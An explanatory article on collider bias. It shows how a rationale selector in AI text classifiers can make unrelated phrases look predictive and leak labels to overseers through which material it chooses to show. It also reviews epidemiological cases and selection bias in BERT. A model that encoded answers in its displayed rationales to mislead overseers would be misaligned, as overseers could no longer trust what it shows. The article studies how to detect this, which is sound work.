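# How a model's own selection of features, documents and reasons can mislead its overseers

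## How can choosing what to look at make unrelated things appear connected?

In many AI systems, one component selects part of the available material, such as a few words of a text or a few documents from a collection, and a later stage draws a conclusion from that selection. People who check the system often see little else. If the selection depends on the answer, the selected material can contain a statistical association that the full material lacks. Statisticians call this collider bias or Berkson's paradox, and the standard account dates from a 1946 paper on hospital records.

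A program that sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative can illustrate how this happens. Its selector reads a whole review and picks out a short phrase, and its predictor gives a verdict based on that phrase alone. An overseer, meaning a person or program that judges the system from what the system shows, sees the phrase and the verdict together, such as "the staff were kind" and "positive". The phrase is the rationale, the part of the input that the selector presents as the basis of the prediction. Researchers have built systems like this since 2016. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two parts train together to make the verdicts accurate. The design is attractive because the predictor cannot use words it never received, so the phrase looks like a complete account of the verdict.

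Now suppose the selector shows the phrase "two nights" or "2 nights". Across all the reviews, half of the reviewers write the number as a word and half as a digit, regardless of how they liked the hotel. The predictor answers "positive" whenever it receives "two nights" and "negative" whenever it receives "2 nights". An overseer who compares these answers with the guests' own star ratings finds them right nine times in ten. They are right so often because the selector shows the phrase mostly from positive reviews that say "two nights" and negative reviews that say "2 nights".

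### Two independent coins

Let T be the spelling (1 for a word, 0 for a digit) and Y the guest's opinion (1 for positive, 0 for negative). Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two are independent, so knowing the spelling doesn't change the probability of a positive opinion: P(Y=1 | T=1) = P(Y=1 | T=0) = 1/2. Liu and colleagues call a pattern trivial when it is independent of the label in the original data, as the spelling is here.

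Mutual information puts a number on the departure from independence. It is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning T:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

Here H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so over all the reviews I(T;Y) = 0.

Let S = 1 when the selector shows the number phrase and S = 0 when it shows something else. The selector shows the phrase with probability 0.9 when T matches Y and with probability 0.1 otherwise. For a thousand reviews the expected counts are these:

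| Spelling | Opinion | All reviews | Chance of showing | Phrase shown | Phrase hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word | positive | 250 | 0.9 | 225 | 25 |
| word | negative | 250 | 0.1 | 25 | 225 |
| digit | positive | 250 | 0.1 | 25 | 225 |
| digit | negative | 250 | 0.9 | 225 | 25 |

Of the 250 reviews in which the overseer sees "two nights", 225 (90%) are positive. Among the shown reviews, the mutual information between spelling and opinion is 0.53 bits, more than half the entropy of Y. The relation is reversed in the reviews where the phrase stays hidden, and only 10% of those with "two nights" are positive. Across both groups, 50% of the reviews with "two nights" are positive.

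So T and Y are independent, but not conditionally independent given S. Neither property implies the other. Conditional independence would require that, once S is known, also knowing T doesn't change the probability of Y, so that P(Y | T, S) = P(Y | S).

The selector isn't given the guest's opinion, Y, which the program is supposed to work out. But it reads the whole review, and the other words ("filthy", "we will be back") give good evidence of Y. Suppose the selector forms an internal estimate of Y from those words, the estimate is correct in 90% of reviews whatever the spelling, and the selector shows the number phrase exactly when the spelling matches the estimate. The phrase then appears with probability 0.9 when T equals Y and 0.1 when it does not, which are the rates in the table. The predictor's 90% accuracy is therefore the selector's accuracy, conveyed through a phrase unrelated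 to the opinion, and the overseer never sees the words the selector used.

If a review has only one phrase of this sort, the phrase will fail to match the estimate half the time, and the selector will have to show something else. But real texts contain many such details, including punctuation, abbreviations and the order in which people mention things. If a review has ten of them, and each independently has a 50% chance of matching the estimate, at least one will match in an average of 1,023 reviews out of 1,024.

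### Berkson's hospital

The best-known example of this effect comes from medicine. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) examined what happens when researchers look for a correlation between two conditions in hospital records. His example was diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. According to Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions*, some doctors at the time thought the two were related and removed gallbladders to treat diabetes.

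Downey works through a simplified version of the argument with a million people, of whom 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, with no relation between the two. Either disease alone gives a person a 5% chance of being in the hospital sample. Someone with both has two separate 5% chances, or 9.75% in all, and someone with neither has a 1% chance. In the hospital sample, cholecystitis affects 5.7% of diabetics and 13.4% of other patients, although it affects 3% of both groups in the population. A doctor who saw only the hospital patients would conclude that diabetes protects against cholecystitis.

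A hospital patient without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, which could be cholecystitis. If the patient does have diabetes, that already explains the admission, so cholecystitis is less likely.

Admission here is a collider, a variable that two others influence, so called because the arrows from its two causes meet at it in a causal diagram. A collider creates an association between its causes only when one looks at cases with a given value of the collider instead of at everybody. Statisticians call this conditioning on the collider. In the review program, the collider is S, because the spelling and the opinion both affect whether the phrase appears. The overseer conditions on S by looking only at cases where the phrase appeared.

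Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, state the condition more generally. The two variables that affect the collider need not be the exposure and outcome themselves, as long as one is associated with the exposure and the other with the outcome. The condition therefore covers a selector that works from its own estimate of Y. Conditioning on something further downstream of the collider can also create the association. An overseer cannot remove it by drawing a random sample from the selector's output, just as a random sample of hospital patients is no improvement on the full hospital register. A larger sample does not help either, because the association is structural. Hernán and colleagues distinguish structural associations, which stay the same size as data accumulate, from chance associations, which shrink.

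Berkson's result includes positive correlations as well as the negative ones people often remember. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) reproduces another of his tables, drawn from a population of ten million in which the diseases are again independent. In the hospital sample, 28 of 576 diabetics (4.9%) have cholecystitis, compared with 1,326 of 40,362 other patients (3.3%), so diabetes appears to go along with gallbladder disease. The correlation is positive here because the admission rates differ from those in the earlier table.

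Hernán and colleagues give a way to think about whether the association between two causes of an effect will be positive or negative. If either cause can produce the effect alone (an "or" mechanism), the causes become negatively associated among the cases that show the effect, because the absence of one points to the other. If the effect needs both (an "and" mechanism), they become positively associated. A causal diagram has the same arrows in both situations, so it can be used to anticipate an association but not its direction. Finding the direction requires the selection probabilities.

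### The odds-ratio rule

Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. The odds ratio compares the odds of Y=1 when T=1 with the odds of Y=1 when T=0, and for two yes-or-no variables it equals 1 exactly when they are independent. Write s11, s10, s01 and s00 for the probability of selection in each combination, with the value of T first and the value of Y second. When T and Y are independent, the probability of each combination among the selected cases is

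P(T=t, Y=y | S=1) = P(T=t) · P(Y=y) · s_ty / P(S=1)

The odds ratio multiplies the entries for (1,1) and (0,0) and divides by the entries for (1,0) and (0,1). Each of P(T=1), P(T=0), P(Y=1) and P(Y=0) then occurs once above the line and once below it, and P(S=1) occurs twice in both places. Everything cancels except the selection probabilities:

odds ratio among selected cases = (s11 · s00) / (s10 · s01)

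For the reviews, this gives an odds ratio of (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81. For the hidden reviews, applying the same rule to the probabilities of staying hidden gives 1/81. The odds ratio for Downey's hospital is (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39, a negative association, and for Berkson's other table it is 1.504. This measure doesn't depend on how common T and Y are, so a rare detail and a frequent one get the same odds ratio if the selector treats them alike.

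Nguyen and colleagues prove the rule as part of a wider theorem, and they note a well-known extension: if T and Y were already associated, selection multiplies their existing odds ratio by the same factor. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, write it in the form that regression models use. They express the logarithm of the selection probability as

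log P(S=1 | T, Y) = δ0 + δ1·T + δ2·Y + δ3·T·Y

and show that the odds ratio changes by the factor exp(δ3). The terms δ1 and δ2 drop out. What matters is δ3, the interaction, which measures how far the joint effect of T and Y on selection departs from the product of their separate effects.

"Interaction" here means interaction on this multiplying scale. Suppose a selector does not check for a match between T and Y. It starts from a 10% chance of showing the phrase, adds 40 percentage points if the number is a word and adds another 40 if the review seems positive. These contributions interact on the multiplying scale, giving (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36, although most people would say they don't because they simply add up. Among the shown reviews, 64% of those with "two nights" are positive, against 83% of those with "2 nights". Any selector that scores features and adds up the scores can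 have this problem. Gkatzionis and colleagues also checked other selection rules numerically, such as the logistic curve common in statistics and machine learning. The interaction term inside those rules was no longer proportional to the bias, but the interaction in a fitted model of the multiplying kind still was, at least for a yes-or-no exposure.

Since selection multiplies the existing odds ratio, it can also weaken, cancel or reverse a real association. Downey shows a similar effect on correlations, using the test scores of about 1,400 young Americans. Overall, their verbal and mathematical scores had a correlation of 0.73. Downey then imagined colleges that admit everyone above a given total score. At a cutoff of 1,200 points, the correlation among admitted students was −0.02, and at 1,320 it was −0.33. Someone who knew only the students at the college with the 1,200-point cutoff would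 conclude that the two skills are unrelated.

### When no association appears

By the rule, selection leaves T and Y unassociated among the selected cases whenever the selection probability is a product of one factor for T and one for Y, because s11·s00 and s10·s01 then contain the same four factors and their ratio is 1. This includes selection that depends on T alone or on Y alone. The table compares these kinds of selection with the matching selector and the adding selector, all for two fair coins. The last three columns give the share of positive reviews among those in which the selector shows the phrase.

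| Selection depends on | s11 | s10 | s01 | s00 | Odds ratio among shown | Positive, "two nights" | Positive, "2 nights" | Positive, all shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match of T and Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| T alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Y alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| product of factors | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
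| sum of contributions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 64% | 83% | 70% |

Selection on T alone does not harm predictions of Y from T. A selector that favors numbers written as words, regardless of what the guest thought, distorts how often such words appear but leaves P(Y | T) unchanged. Epidemiology has a similar result for selection on the disease alone. *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies* (Walter, 1980) showed that the bias in a hospital study may be negligible when the risk factor is not a direct cause of admission.

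In the product case, with the probabilities in the table, T and Y are not associated among the shown reviews, but they are among the hidden ones, with an odds ratio of 0.18. Hernán and colleagues explain that when two independent variables both affect a collider, they always become associated for at least one of its values. An overseer who finds no association among the shown cases therefore cannot infer that the selector ignored T or Y.

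### What the appearance of a phrase gives away

In the row for selection on Y alone, the spelling of the number in a displayed phrase carries no information about the opinion. But 90% of the reviews that display the number phrase are positive, so its appearance alone predicts the opinion. A predictor that ignored the spelling and answered "positive" when the number phrase appeared and "negative" when something else did would be right 90% of the time.

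A selector can thus pass on the answer in two distinct ways: through the value of what it shows, and through the fact that it shows it. Let Z stand for what the predictor receives about the number phrase, either its spelling or a blank. The total information then splits exactly into two terms:

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;S) + P(S=1) · I(Y;T | S=1)

The term I(Y;S) is the information that selection itself gives about Y. The other term is the information in the spelling, counted only for reviews that show it. For the matching selector, I(Y;S) is zero because positive and negative reviews display the phrase equally often, and the spelling contributes 0.5 × 0.53, or about 0.27 bits. For the selector that depends on Y alone, selection contributes 0.53 bits and the spelling contributes none. Both terms contribute for the adding selector. They also both contribute in Downey's hospital, where the diseases become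 associated and, separately, the share of people with cholecystitis rises from 3% in the population to 13% in the sample.

Only the spelling term is collider bias between T and Y. Information in the fact of selection is called encoding, and it requires a different check. Comparing "two nights" with "2 nights" among the shown reviews will reveal the matching selector, but not the selector that depends on Y alone. Detecting that one requires also counting the reviews in which the phrase stayed hidden.

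The literature does not always distinguish between a selector whose choice signals the label and one whose choice makes two unrelated things correlate. Liu and colleagues show a beer review with a positive label for the beer's appearance, from which the selector picked only a full stop. They explain that the selector includes a full stop in the rationale for positive reviews and omits it for negative ones, and the predictor learns to rely on its presence. Ordinary reviews of both kinds contain full stops, so the label is revealed only by whether the selector picks one. Their formal analysis instead covers a pattern with two values, one of which appears more often with positive labels after selection, as in the example of the two coins. Liu and colleagues attribute both cases to the same oversight in earlier work, which treated the selected pairs as draws from the distribution P(Y,Z) when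 they come from P(Y,Z | g), where g is the particular selector in use. This diagnosis applies to both cases, but it doesn't determine which one is present in a given system.

An overseer who compares percentages can misjudge how much a genuine feature matters, even where the selector has created no false one. Selection on Y alone leaves the odds ratio unchanged, but other measures may change. Suppose 80% of the reviews that praise the staff are positive, against 20% of the rest, so that praise makes a positive opinion four times as likely. If the overseer sees 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, the shares in that sample are 97% and 69%. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.4, while the odds ratio stays at 16. Gkatzionis and colleagues derive the general formula, in which the bias in such risk ratios depends on how strongly the outcome affects selection as well as on the interaction.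 *Invited Commentary* (2017), a note in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, makes the related point that conditioning on a factor that influences the outcome and is independent of the exposure can bias a result, even though the factor is not a collider, if, among other conditions, the exposure has a real effect.

### A true association and a false conclusion

The association among selected cases is real. Of the reviews that display "two nights", 90% are positive, and the figure will hold for new reviews that pass through the same selector. Similarly, a hospital planning its wards should use the disease rates among its own patients, even if the rates outside differ. The mistake is to assume that the association also holds for cases outside the selected group.

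One way to misread the pattern is to treat it as a fact about the whole population. If the predictor received the number phrase from reviews picked at random, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. A new selector with different habits could also lower accuracy to 50%, or even reverse the pattern, without any change in the guests or how they write.

The other way is to read it as causal. Changing "2 nights" to "two nights" in a review may change what the selector shows and what the predictor answers, but it does not make the guest any happier. The doctors who removed gallbladders to treat diabetes assumed the association they had noticed was causal. If it arose from which patients were admitted to hospital, it gave them no reason to operate.

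Confounding occurs when two variables share a common cause. It also leads to false conclusions about causes and is easy to mistake for collider bias. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often because smoking leads to both. In the hotel example, there would be confounding if business travellers tended to write digits and also tended to be harder to please. Spelling and opinion would then be associated across all reviews, before a selector chose any of them, and the association would disappear if business travellers were compared only with each other.

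An analyst can correct for confounding by conditioning on the common cause, but corrects for collider bias by not conditioning on the common effect, or by restoring the cases that selection removed. Someone who sees only the displayed phrases cannot tell which problem is present, because either can produce the same 90% agreement. Someone with the full reviews can tell, because a confounded association appears across all of them and one created by the selector does not.

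### Selection that took place before training

In the review program, selection happens separately for each input while the system runs. It can also happen earlier, when people assemble a model's training texts. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words.

McMilin uses Wikipedia as an example. A person's sex at birth does not depend on the year, so knowing that someone was born in 1801 does not help in guessing their sex. It does help if the person has a Wikipedia page, because getting a page takes some recognition, and women in earlier periods had less access to the resources that bring it. Birth year and gender both affect that access, and therefore who gets a page, so the two are correlated in Wikipedia's biographies, which are a selected sample in Berkson's sense.

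McMilin tested whether the models had learned the association by giving them sentences with no information about gender, such as one about someone who was a teenager in 1953, and having them fill in the pronoun. McMilin put each year or country into sixty such sentences, using years from 1801 to 2001 and the ten highest and ten lowest countries in a ranking of gender equality. The probability of a male or female pronoun changed with the year and the country. Larger versions of the models showed no clear tendency to do better or worse.

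These results show that the models had learned the association, but they are weaker evidence of where it came from. McMilin assumed the causal diagram and did not measure access to resources, so other features of the texts, such as whom writers chose to mention in passing, may have contributed.

A model trained on such a collection has only the selected cases, so it cannot compare them with the ones left out. It learns patterns that hold only for people with a page as if they held for people in general. McMilin concluded that the training data alone could not undo this, and proposed using the false association to identify sentences that do not determine which pronoun to use. The hotel program is easier to examine because the rest of each review still exists when the selector shows its phrase. Even if the reviews were a perfectly representative sample with no link between spelling and opinion,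 the selector would still produce one.

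## What did epidemiology learn from samples that misled it?

Berkson's hospital example was hypothetical, but epidemiologists have since found similar reversals in real records. They have argued for decades about how many of these reversals collider bias explains. The best-documented disputes concern the babies of women who smoke, people with obesity who already have heart disease, and patients in the first year of COVID-19.

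### Smoking and low-weight babies

About sixty years ago, the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy compared newborns whose mothers smoked with newborns whose mothers did not. The smokers' babies died more often overall, but among babies of low birth weight (usually defined as under 2,500 grams), the smokers' babies died less often. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* puts the crossover at about 3,000 grams, above which the smokers' babies have the higher death rate.

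The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, quoted in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (2017), offers an explanation for why smoking appears to protect the smallest babies in these figures. Low weight has several causes, including smoking, malnutrition and birth defects. If the mother smoked, that is probably why her baby is small, whereas a non-smoker's small baby must have some other cause, which may be far more dangerous.

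The invented figures below show how this can reverse the comparison even when smoking raises the death rate both among babies with a defect and among babies without one.

| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Babies with a birth defect, all of low weight | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Low-weight babies without a defect | 4,900 | 14,700 |
| Death rate with a defect | 20% | 25% |
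| Death rate without a defect | 1% | 2% |
| Deaths among all babies | 1,380 (1.4%) | 2,460 (2.5%) |
| Deaths among low-weight babies | 449 of 6,900 (6.5%) | 794 of 16,700 (4.8%) |

Smoking adds 9,800 small but otherwise healthy babies to the low-weight group, which lowers the group's average death rate. Babies with a defect make up 29% of the non-smokers' low-weight babies but only 12% of the smokers'. Birth weight is the collider because smoking and birth defects both affect it. Death comes later and cannot influence birth weight, but defects also affect survival, which is enough to distort the comparison.

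Some researchers don't accept hidden causes as the explanation. The same crossover appears between twins and single babies, between older and younger mothers, and between women with and without high blood pressure. It also appears when researchers group babies by length of pregnancy instead of weight. One school traces it to the denominator of the death rate. The usual rate at 30 weeks divides deaths by the births in that week. Dividing instead by all the fetuses still in the womb at 30 weeks, most of which will be born later, removes the crossover. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019) attributes the crossover to the birth rate climbing earlier in pregnancy in high-risk groups, so that their early births include a larger share of babies in good condition.

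*Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) continues the argument with preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Attempts to separate the effects of preeclampsia from those of the early births it leads to suggest that the condition itself protects babies and that only the early births are harmful. But doctors often deliver these babies early to prevent a stillbirth, so early births in this group may have different causes from early births elsewhere.

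### Obesity among people who are already ill

Studies of patients with heart disease, diabetes and other chronic illnesses have often found that those with obesity live longer. *The obesity paradox* (Banack and Kaufman, 2014) examined a 1988 to 1994 US health survey of 17,636 adults, with death records up to 2006. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education and smoking, people with obesity were 1.24 times as likely to die as other participants. The ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.91) among participants with cardiovascular disease and 1.30 among those without it.

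Their explanation has the same form as VanderWeele's. Suppose a gene variant raises the risk of both heart disease and death. A heart patient without obesity must have developed heart disease for some other reason, perhaps the gene, while a patient with obesity may have developed it because of weight alone. The patients without obesity therefore carry the variant more often and die at a higher rate.

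Banack and Kaufman then asked whether the bias could be large enough to explain the apparent protection. They divided 0.79 by a range of values for the selection factor, which is the ratio of selection probabilities in the odds-ratio rule. With a factor of 0.8 the apparent protection vanishes, and with 0.6 the estimate rises to 1.32, which would make obesity harmful. They considered 0.6 realistic because far fewer than 60% of the participants had heart disease, but that does not follow. The factor depends on how the chance of selection differs between the four combinations of obesity and death, not on how many people end up in the sample. For example, selecting 5% of the participants at random would give a factor of 1.

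In their appendix, they are more careful about what the calculation can establish. They simulate two worlds of 10,000 people each. In World A, obesity harms everyone, and a hidden factor causes both heart disease and death. In World B, there is no hidden factor, and obesity protects people with heart disease. Among heart patients, the odds ratio for death associated with obesity was 0.51 in World A and 0.69 in World B. The correction changed these to 1.76 and 1.77, the odds ratios in the two full populations. It removed the apparent benefit in both worlds, even though the benefit was real in World B, so a successful correction cannot show that a benefit was false.

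In a second analysis of the survey, *Does selection bias explain the obesity paradox among individuals with cardiovascular disease?* (2015), Banack and Kaufman found that people with obesity had 3 more deaths per 100 than people without it overall, but 12 fewer per 100 among heart patients. They concluded that unmeasured causes shared by heart disease and death were enough to explain the reversal.

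### Is the bias large enough?

Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, disagreed. They built a model with four yes-or-no variables (obesity, diabetes, death and one hidden factor), each present in about half the population. They varied the strength of the links that produce the bias from −3 to 3 on the log-odds scale, where 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. In the version where obesity multiplies the odds of death by 2.7, obesity appeared protective among people with diabetes only when those links were all close to 3, and even then the false protection was small. They argued that a hidden factor that powerful was unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

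They also cited a protective effect of obesity in the general population, where the sample is not limited to people with a disease. Their source is a 2013 meta-analysis that Banack and Kaufman cite for the opposite claim, that obesity raises the risk of death.

Viallon and Dufournet (2016), in *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?*, found an error in the model's benchmark. Sperrin and colleagues wanted to compare the association with obesity's effect on deaths among people with diabetes. Some of those people have diabetes only because of their obesity, so the effect must include any harm from the diabetes, but the formula left this out. If obesity kills only by causing diabetes and there is no hidden factor, patients with diabetes die at the same rate whether or not they have obesity, even though obesity has killed some of them. Sperrin and colleagues put the effect at zero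 in such a case. When the effect is calculated correctly, many settings of the same model produce both a harmful effect and a protective association.

Whether the original argument holds depends on which effect of obesity is in question. One can also ask how obesity would affect death if everyone had diabetes, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Viallon and Dufournet accepted that the original argument is mostly valid for this effect. But when they allowed obesity, diabetes and the hidden factor to modify each other's effects on death, they found some settings in which the association had the wrong sign.

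Vansteelandt (2017), in *Asking too much of epidemiologic studies*, thought that neither version of the question was much use to doctors, who need to know whether losing weight after a diagnosis helps. Answering that requires data on how patients' weight changed after they became ill. Vansteelandt also suspected that models with a single yes-or-no hidden factor understate the bias, and gave a formula for continuous variables. If obesity A and the hidden factor U are independent, but both correlate with the disease M, then among people with the same value of M, a rise of one standard deviation in A goes with a change in U of

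−ρ_MU · ρ_MA / (1 − ρ_MA²)

standard deviations, where ρ is a correlation. If both correlations are 0.3, the result is −0.10, and if both are 0.6 it is −0.56. The bias in the estimated effect of obesity on the outcome is this number multiplied by the effect of U on the outcome. If that effect is also 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the bias is −0.03 or −0.34. Doubling the strength of all three links makes it eleven times as large. The same mechanism can therefore be negligible in one study and decisive in another.

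Researchers who cannot measure the hidden factor can still calculate how strong it would have to be. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, explain a limit that Smith and VanderWeele derived. Suppose the hidden factor multiplies the risk of the disease by R_D and the risk of death by R_Y, both among people with obesity and among others. The bias can then change the risk ratio by at most a factor of

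(R_Y · R_D / (R_Y + R_D − 1))²

The limit is 1.8 if R_D and R_Y are both 2, and 5.2 if both are 4. In the US survey, turning no effect into a ratio of 0.79 takes a factor of 1/0.79, or 1.27, which is possible once R_D and R_Y both reach 1.5. Turning a harmful 1.24 into 0.79 takes a factor of 1.57, which requires both to be about 1.8.

These requirements seem small compared with the twentyfold odds in the model of Sperrin and colleagues. But the limit allows for the hidden factor being spread across the patients in the most misleading way possible, whereas Sperrin and colleagues calculate the spread from the assumed links. A limit close to 1 can rule out collider bias as the explanation, while a high limit only leaves it possible.

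NYU College of Global Public Health (2017) reported in *"Obesity Paradox" Not Found When Measuring New Cases of Cardiovascular Disease* that the paradox was absent in newly diagnosed patients. These patients are still selected by their disease, so the collider bias that Banack and Kaufman describe should affect them too. The paradox's absence points to something that happens later, such as weight loss in the sickest patients, or to further selection among those who survive long enough to enter a study of established disease. *Association of body mass index and long-term mortality in patients* (2023) calls collider bias at least a partial explanation of the paradox, and *Reverse epidemiology of obesity paradox* (2024) concludes that this bias cannot explain all of the paradox.

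### Who got tested for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, researchers looked for risk factors in the available records, which mostly came from people who had been tested or admitted to hospital. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020. In this version, frontline health workers are tested whatever their symptoms, while other people are tested only if they are ill enough to need hospital care. Health workers in the sample therefore seem to have milder disease than everyone else in it.

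Suppose all health workers and all severely ill people get a test, but only 1% of everyone else does. The factor in the odds-ratio rule is then (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 1) = 0.01. If health work multiplied the odds of severe illness by ten, it would appear to cut them by 90% among the people tested.

Griffith and colleagues examined who got tested in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about half a million volunteers. Only 1,410 of 486,967 participants had test data. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 (32%), including frailty, medication, air pollution and genetic ancestry, were associated with having been tested. Not all 811 would necessarily show a false association with infection, because the size of any bias depends on how each characteristic combines with infection in affecting who gets a test. But these associations make it very hard to argue that the tested people were a random sample.

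ACE inhibitors, a common treatment for high blood pressure, seemed harmful or protective depending on the sample. Users of a symptom-tracking app who took them were twice as likely as other users to report COVID-19 symptoms. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs looked mildly protective. The app's researchers calculated that selective participation alone could explain the association.

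Griffith and colleagues ran a similar calculation for smoking, after a report that smokers were less likely to catch the virus. They assumed that smoking had no effect, that 27% of the population smoked, and that only 5% of the sample did. They then varied the other influences on selection. In 40% of the combinations, smoking appeared either to double the odds of infection or to halve them. The 40% is not the probability that the report was wrong, since some combinations are more plausible than others. The calculation also assumes that selection produced the whole gap between 27% and 5%. Still, it shows that a twofold association can arise in such a sample without unusual selection.

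### Two attempts to measure the bias

Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, studied COVID-19 patients at a London hospital trust. In the first wave, after adjustment for age, existing illness and other factors, Black patients died at 0.63 times the rate of White patients (0.39 to 1.00). Studies of less restricted populations had found a higher risk among Black people. The team estimated each group's chance of admission from national health records and gave more weight to patients from groups less likely to be admitted, which raised the ratio to 1.06.

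The odds-ratio rule explains the direction of the change. In the national figures, 0.238% of Black adults who survived the first wave had a hospital stay with COVID-19, compared with 0.126% of White adults. Learoyd and colleagues assumed that 90% of the people who died had been in hospital, whatever their ethnicity. The selection factor is (0.9 × 0.00126) / (0.9 × 0.00238) = 0.53, so even if both groups had the same risk of dying in the population, Black patients in hospital would appear to have about half the odds of dying that White patients had.

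The 90% cancels out of this ratio. It later proved too high, since only 72% to 82% of Londoners who died of COVID-19 died in hospital, but changing it made little difference to the results. The share would not cancel if it differed between ethnic groups, and the team had no data on whether it did. They guessed, from news reports of reluctance to seek care, that minority patients who died were less likely to have reached hospital. Under that assumption, the estimated risks rose markedly.

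The corrected figure is also imprecise, with an interval (0.56 to 2.00) that includes the uncorrected 0.63. The main sign that the correction worked is that it brought the result closer to other studies. With patients from the second wave included, ordinary adjustment alone gave 0.91 and weighting gave 1.29 (0.87 to 1.93).

A firmer test was possible in Denmark because its registers cover both the patients and everyone else. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of potential collider bias*, estimated how long-term exposure to air pollution affects the risk of dying from COVID-19, first among all residents aged 30 or over and then among patients only. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time, for an increase in fine particles of 0.55 micrograms per cubic metre.

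| Group | People | COVID-19 deaths | Hazard ratio | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 3,721,810 | 2,557 | 1.23 | not needed |
| Tested positive | 138,742 | 2,549 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Admitted to hospital | 11,270 | 1,869 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

The estimated hazard ratio was 12% lower among people who tested positive than among all residents, and 15% lower among those in hospital. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to collider bias, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Nearly everyone who died had tested positive, so the figure for all residents combines pollution's effect on catching the virus with its effect on dying once infected, while the figure for infected people includes only the latter. If pollution raised infections by about 14%, the hazard ratio would fall from 1.23 to 1.08 without any collider bias.

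For fine particles, weighting closed most of the gap between the estimate from people who tested positive and the national estimate for all residents, but it closed less than half of the gap for hospital patients. For nitrogen dioxide, another pollutant, weighting overcorrected. Among people who tested positive, it raised the hazard ratio from 1.04 to 1.39, which is 19% above the national estimate. Researchers could detect the overcorrection only because they had the national estimate.

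### Working lessons, and how far they apply to AI

A diagram of how people entered the sample, drawn before the analysis, would have made several of these errors easier to see. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, recommends such diagrams to librarians who help researchers collect published studies. In one example, a team studying whether kidney disease leads to heart attacks searches only journals useful to clinicians. Both conditions bring people into contact with doctors, so this search could make kidney disease look protective. The filter selects documents instead of patients, as an AI system does when it searches for sources.

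A diagram shows where bias could arise, but the size of the bias depends on how strong the links are. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues consider size the more important question in practice. They report that the bias is typically below 5% when the exposure and the outcome each share a different hidden cause with the collider but don't affect it directly, though it can reach 10% to 25% if the factors interact or are very common.

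Data on the people left out of a sample are more useful than any calculation of what might have happened to them. Griffith and colleagues call a sample nested when it is part of a larger group that researchers also have data on, as with the Danish patients. Even if a nested sample matches the larger group on each characteristic separately, it may still be biased, because selection can depend on combinations of characteristics.

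An AI selector creates associations in the same way, but its overseer can often investigate them more easily than a hospital researcher can. The phrases that the hotel program displays are a nested sample, because the full reviews they come from are available. The overseer can also change a review, run the selector again and record what it picks, while a hospital researcher can't observe the same patient's admission both with and without diabetes.

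In both fields, predictions can be accurate even when the sample is biased. Griffith and colleagues point out that collider bias can even improve predictions, provided the same kind of selection applies when the model is built and when it is used. A model that predicts who tests positive, built from people tested in London, may work well for people tested in the north-east of England but badly for people who were never tested. The hotel program's accuracy doesn't reveal bias either, because the same selector is always used.

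The comparison is limited because selection by a trained model is likely to be stronger than selection by a hospital. Hospitals admit people who need care, and nobody tunes the admission rules to make one disease predict another. Any resulting association is a by-product, and it can stay small if even one of the diseases has little effect on admission. Training adjusts a selector to make the predictor more accurate, and a phrase that matches the answer only because of selection can improve accuracy as much as one with a real connection to it. The modest bias in the Danish data is therefore no reason to expect a modest bias from a trained selector. In the hotel example, a selector that was right about the guest's opinion nine times in ten was enough to produce an odds ratio of 81.

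## Can a feature selector create a correlation that the data do not contain?

The selector in the hotel example followed a made-up rule of showing the number phrase when its spelling matched the estimated opinion. Training might produce such a rule in a real system, even though nobody would write one in. Most of the evidence on this comes from selective rationalization, the text classification method that the hotel program illustrates.

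### How the two parts train together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the method to make neural networks' predictions easier to check. They tested it mainly on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately but discuss them all in one text. If a model predicts the appearance rating, its rationale should come from what the reviewer wrote about appearance.

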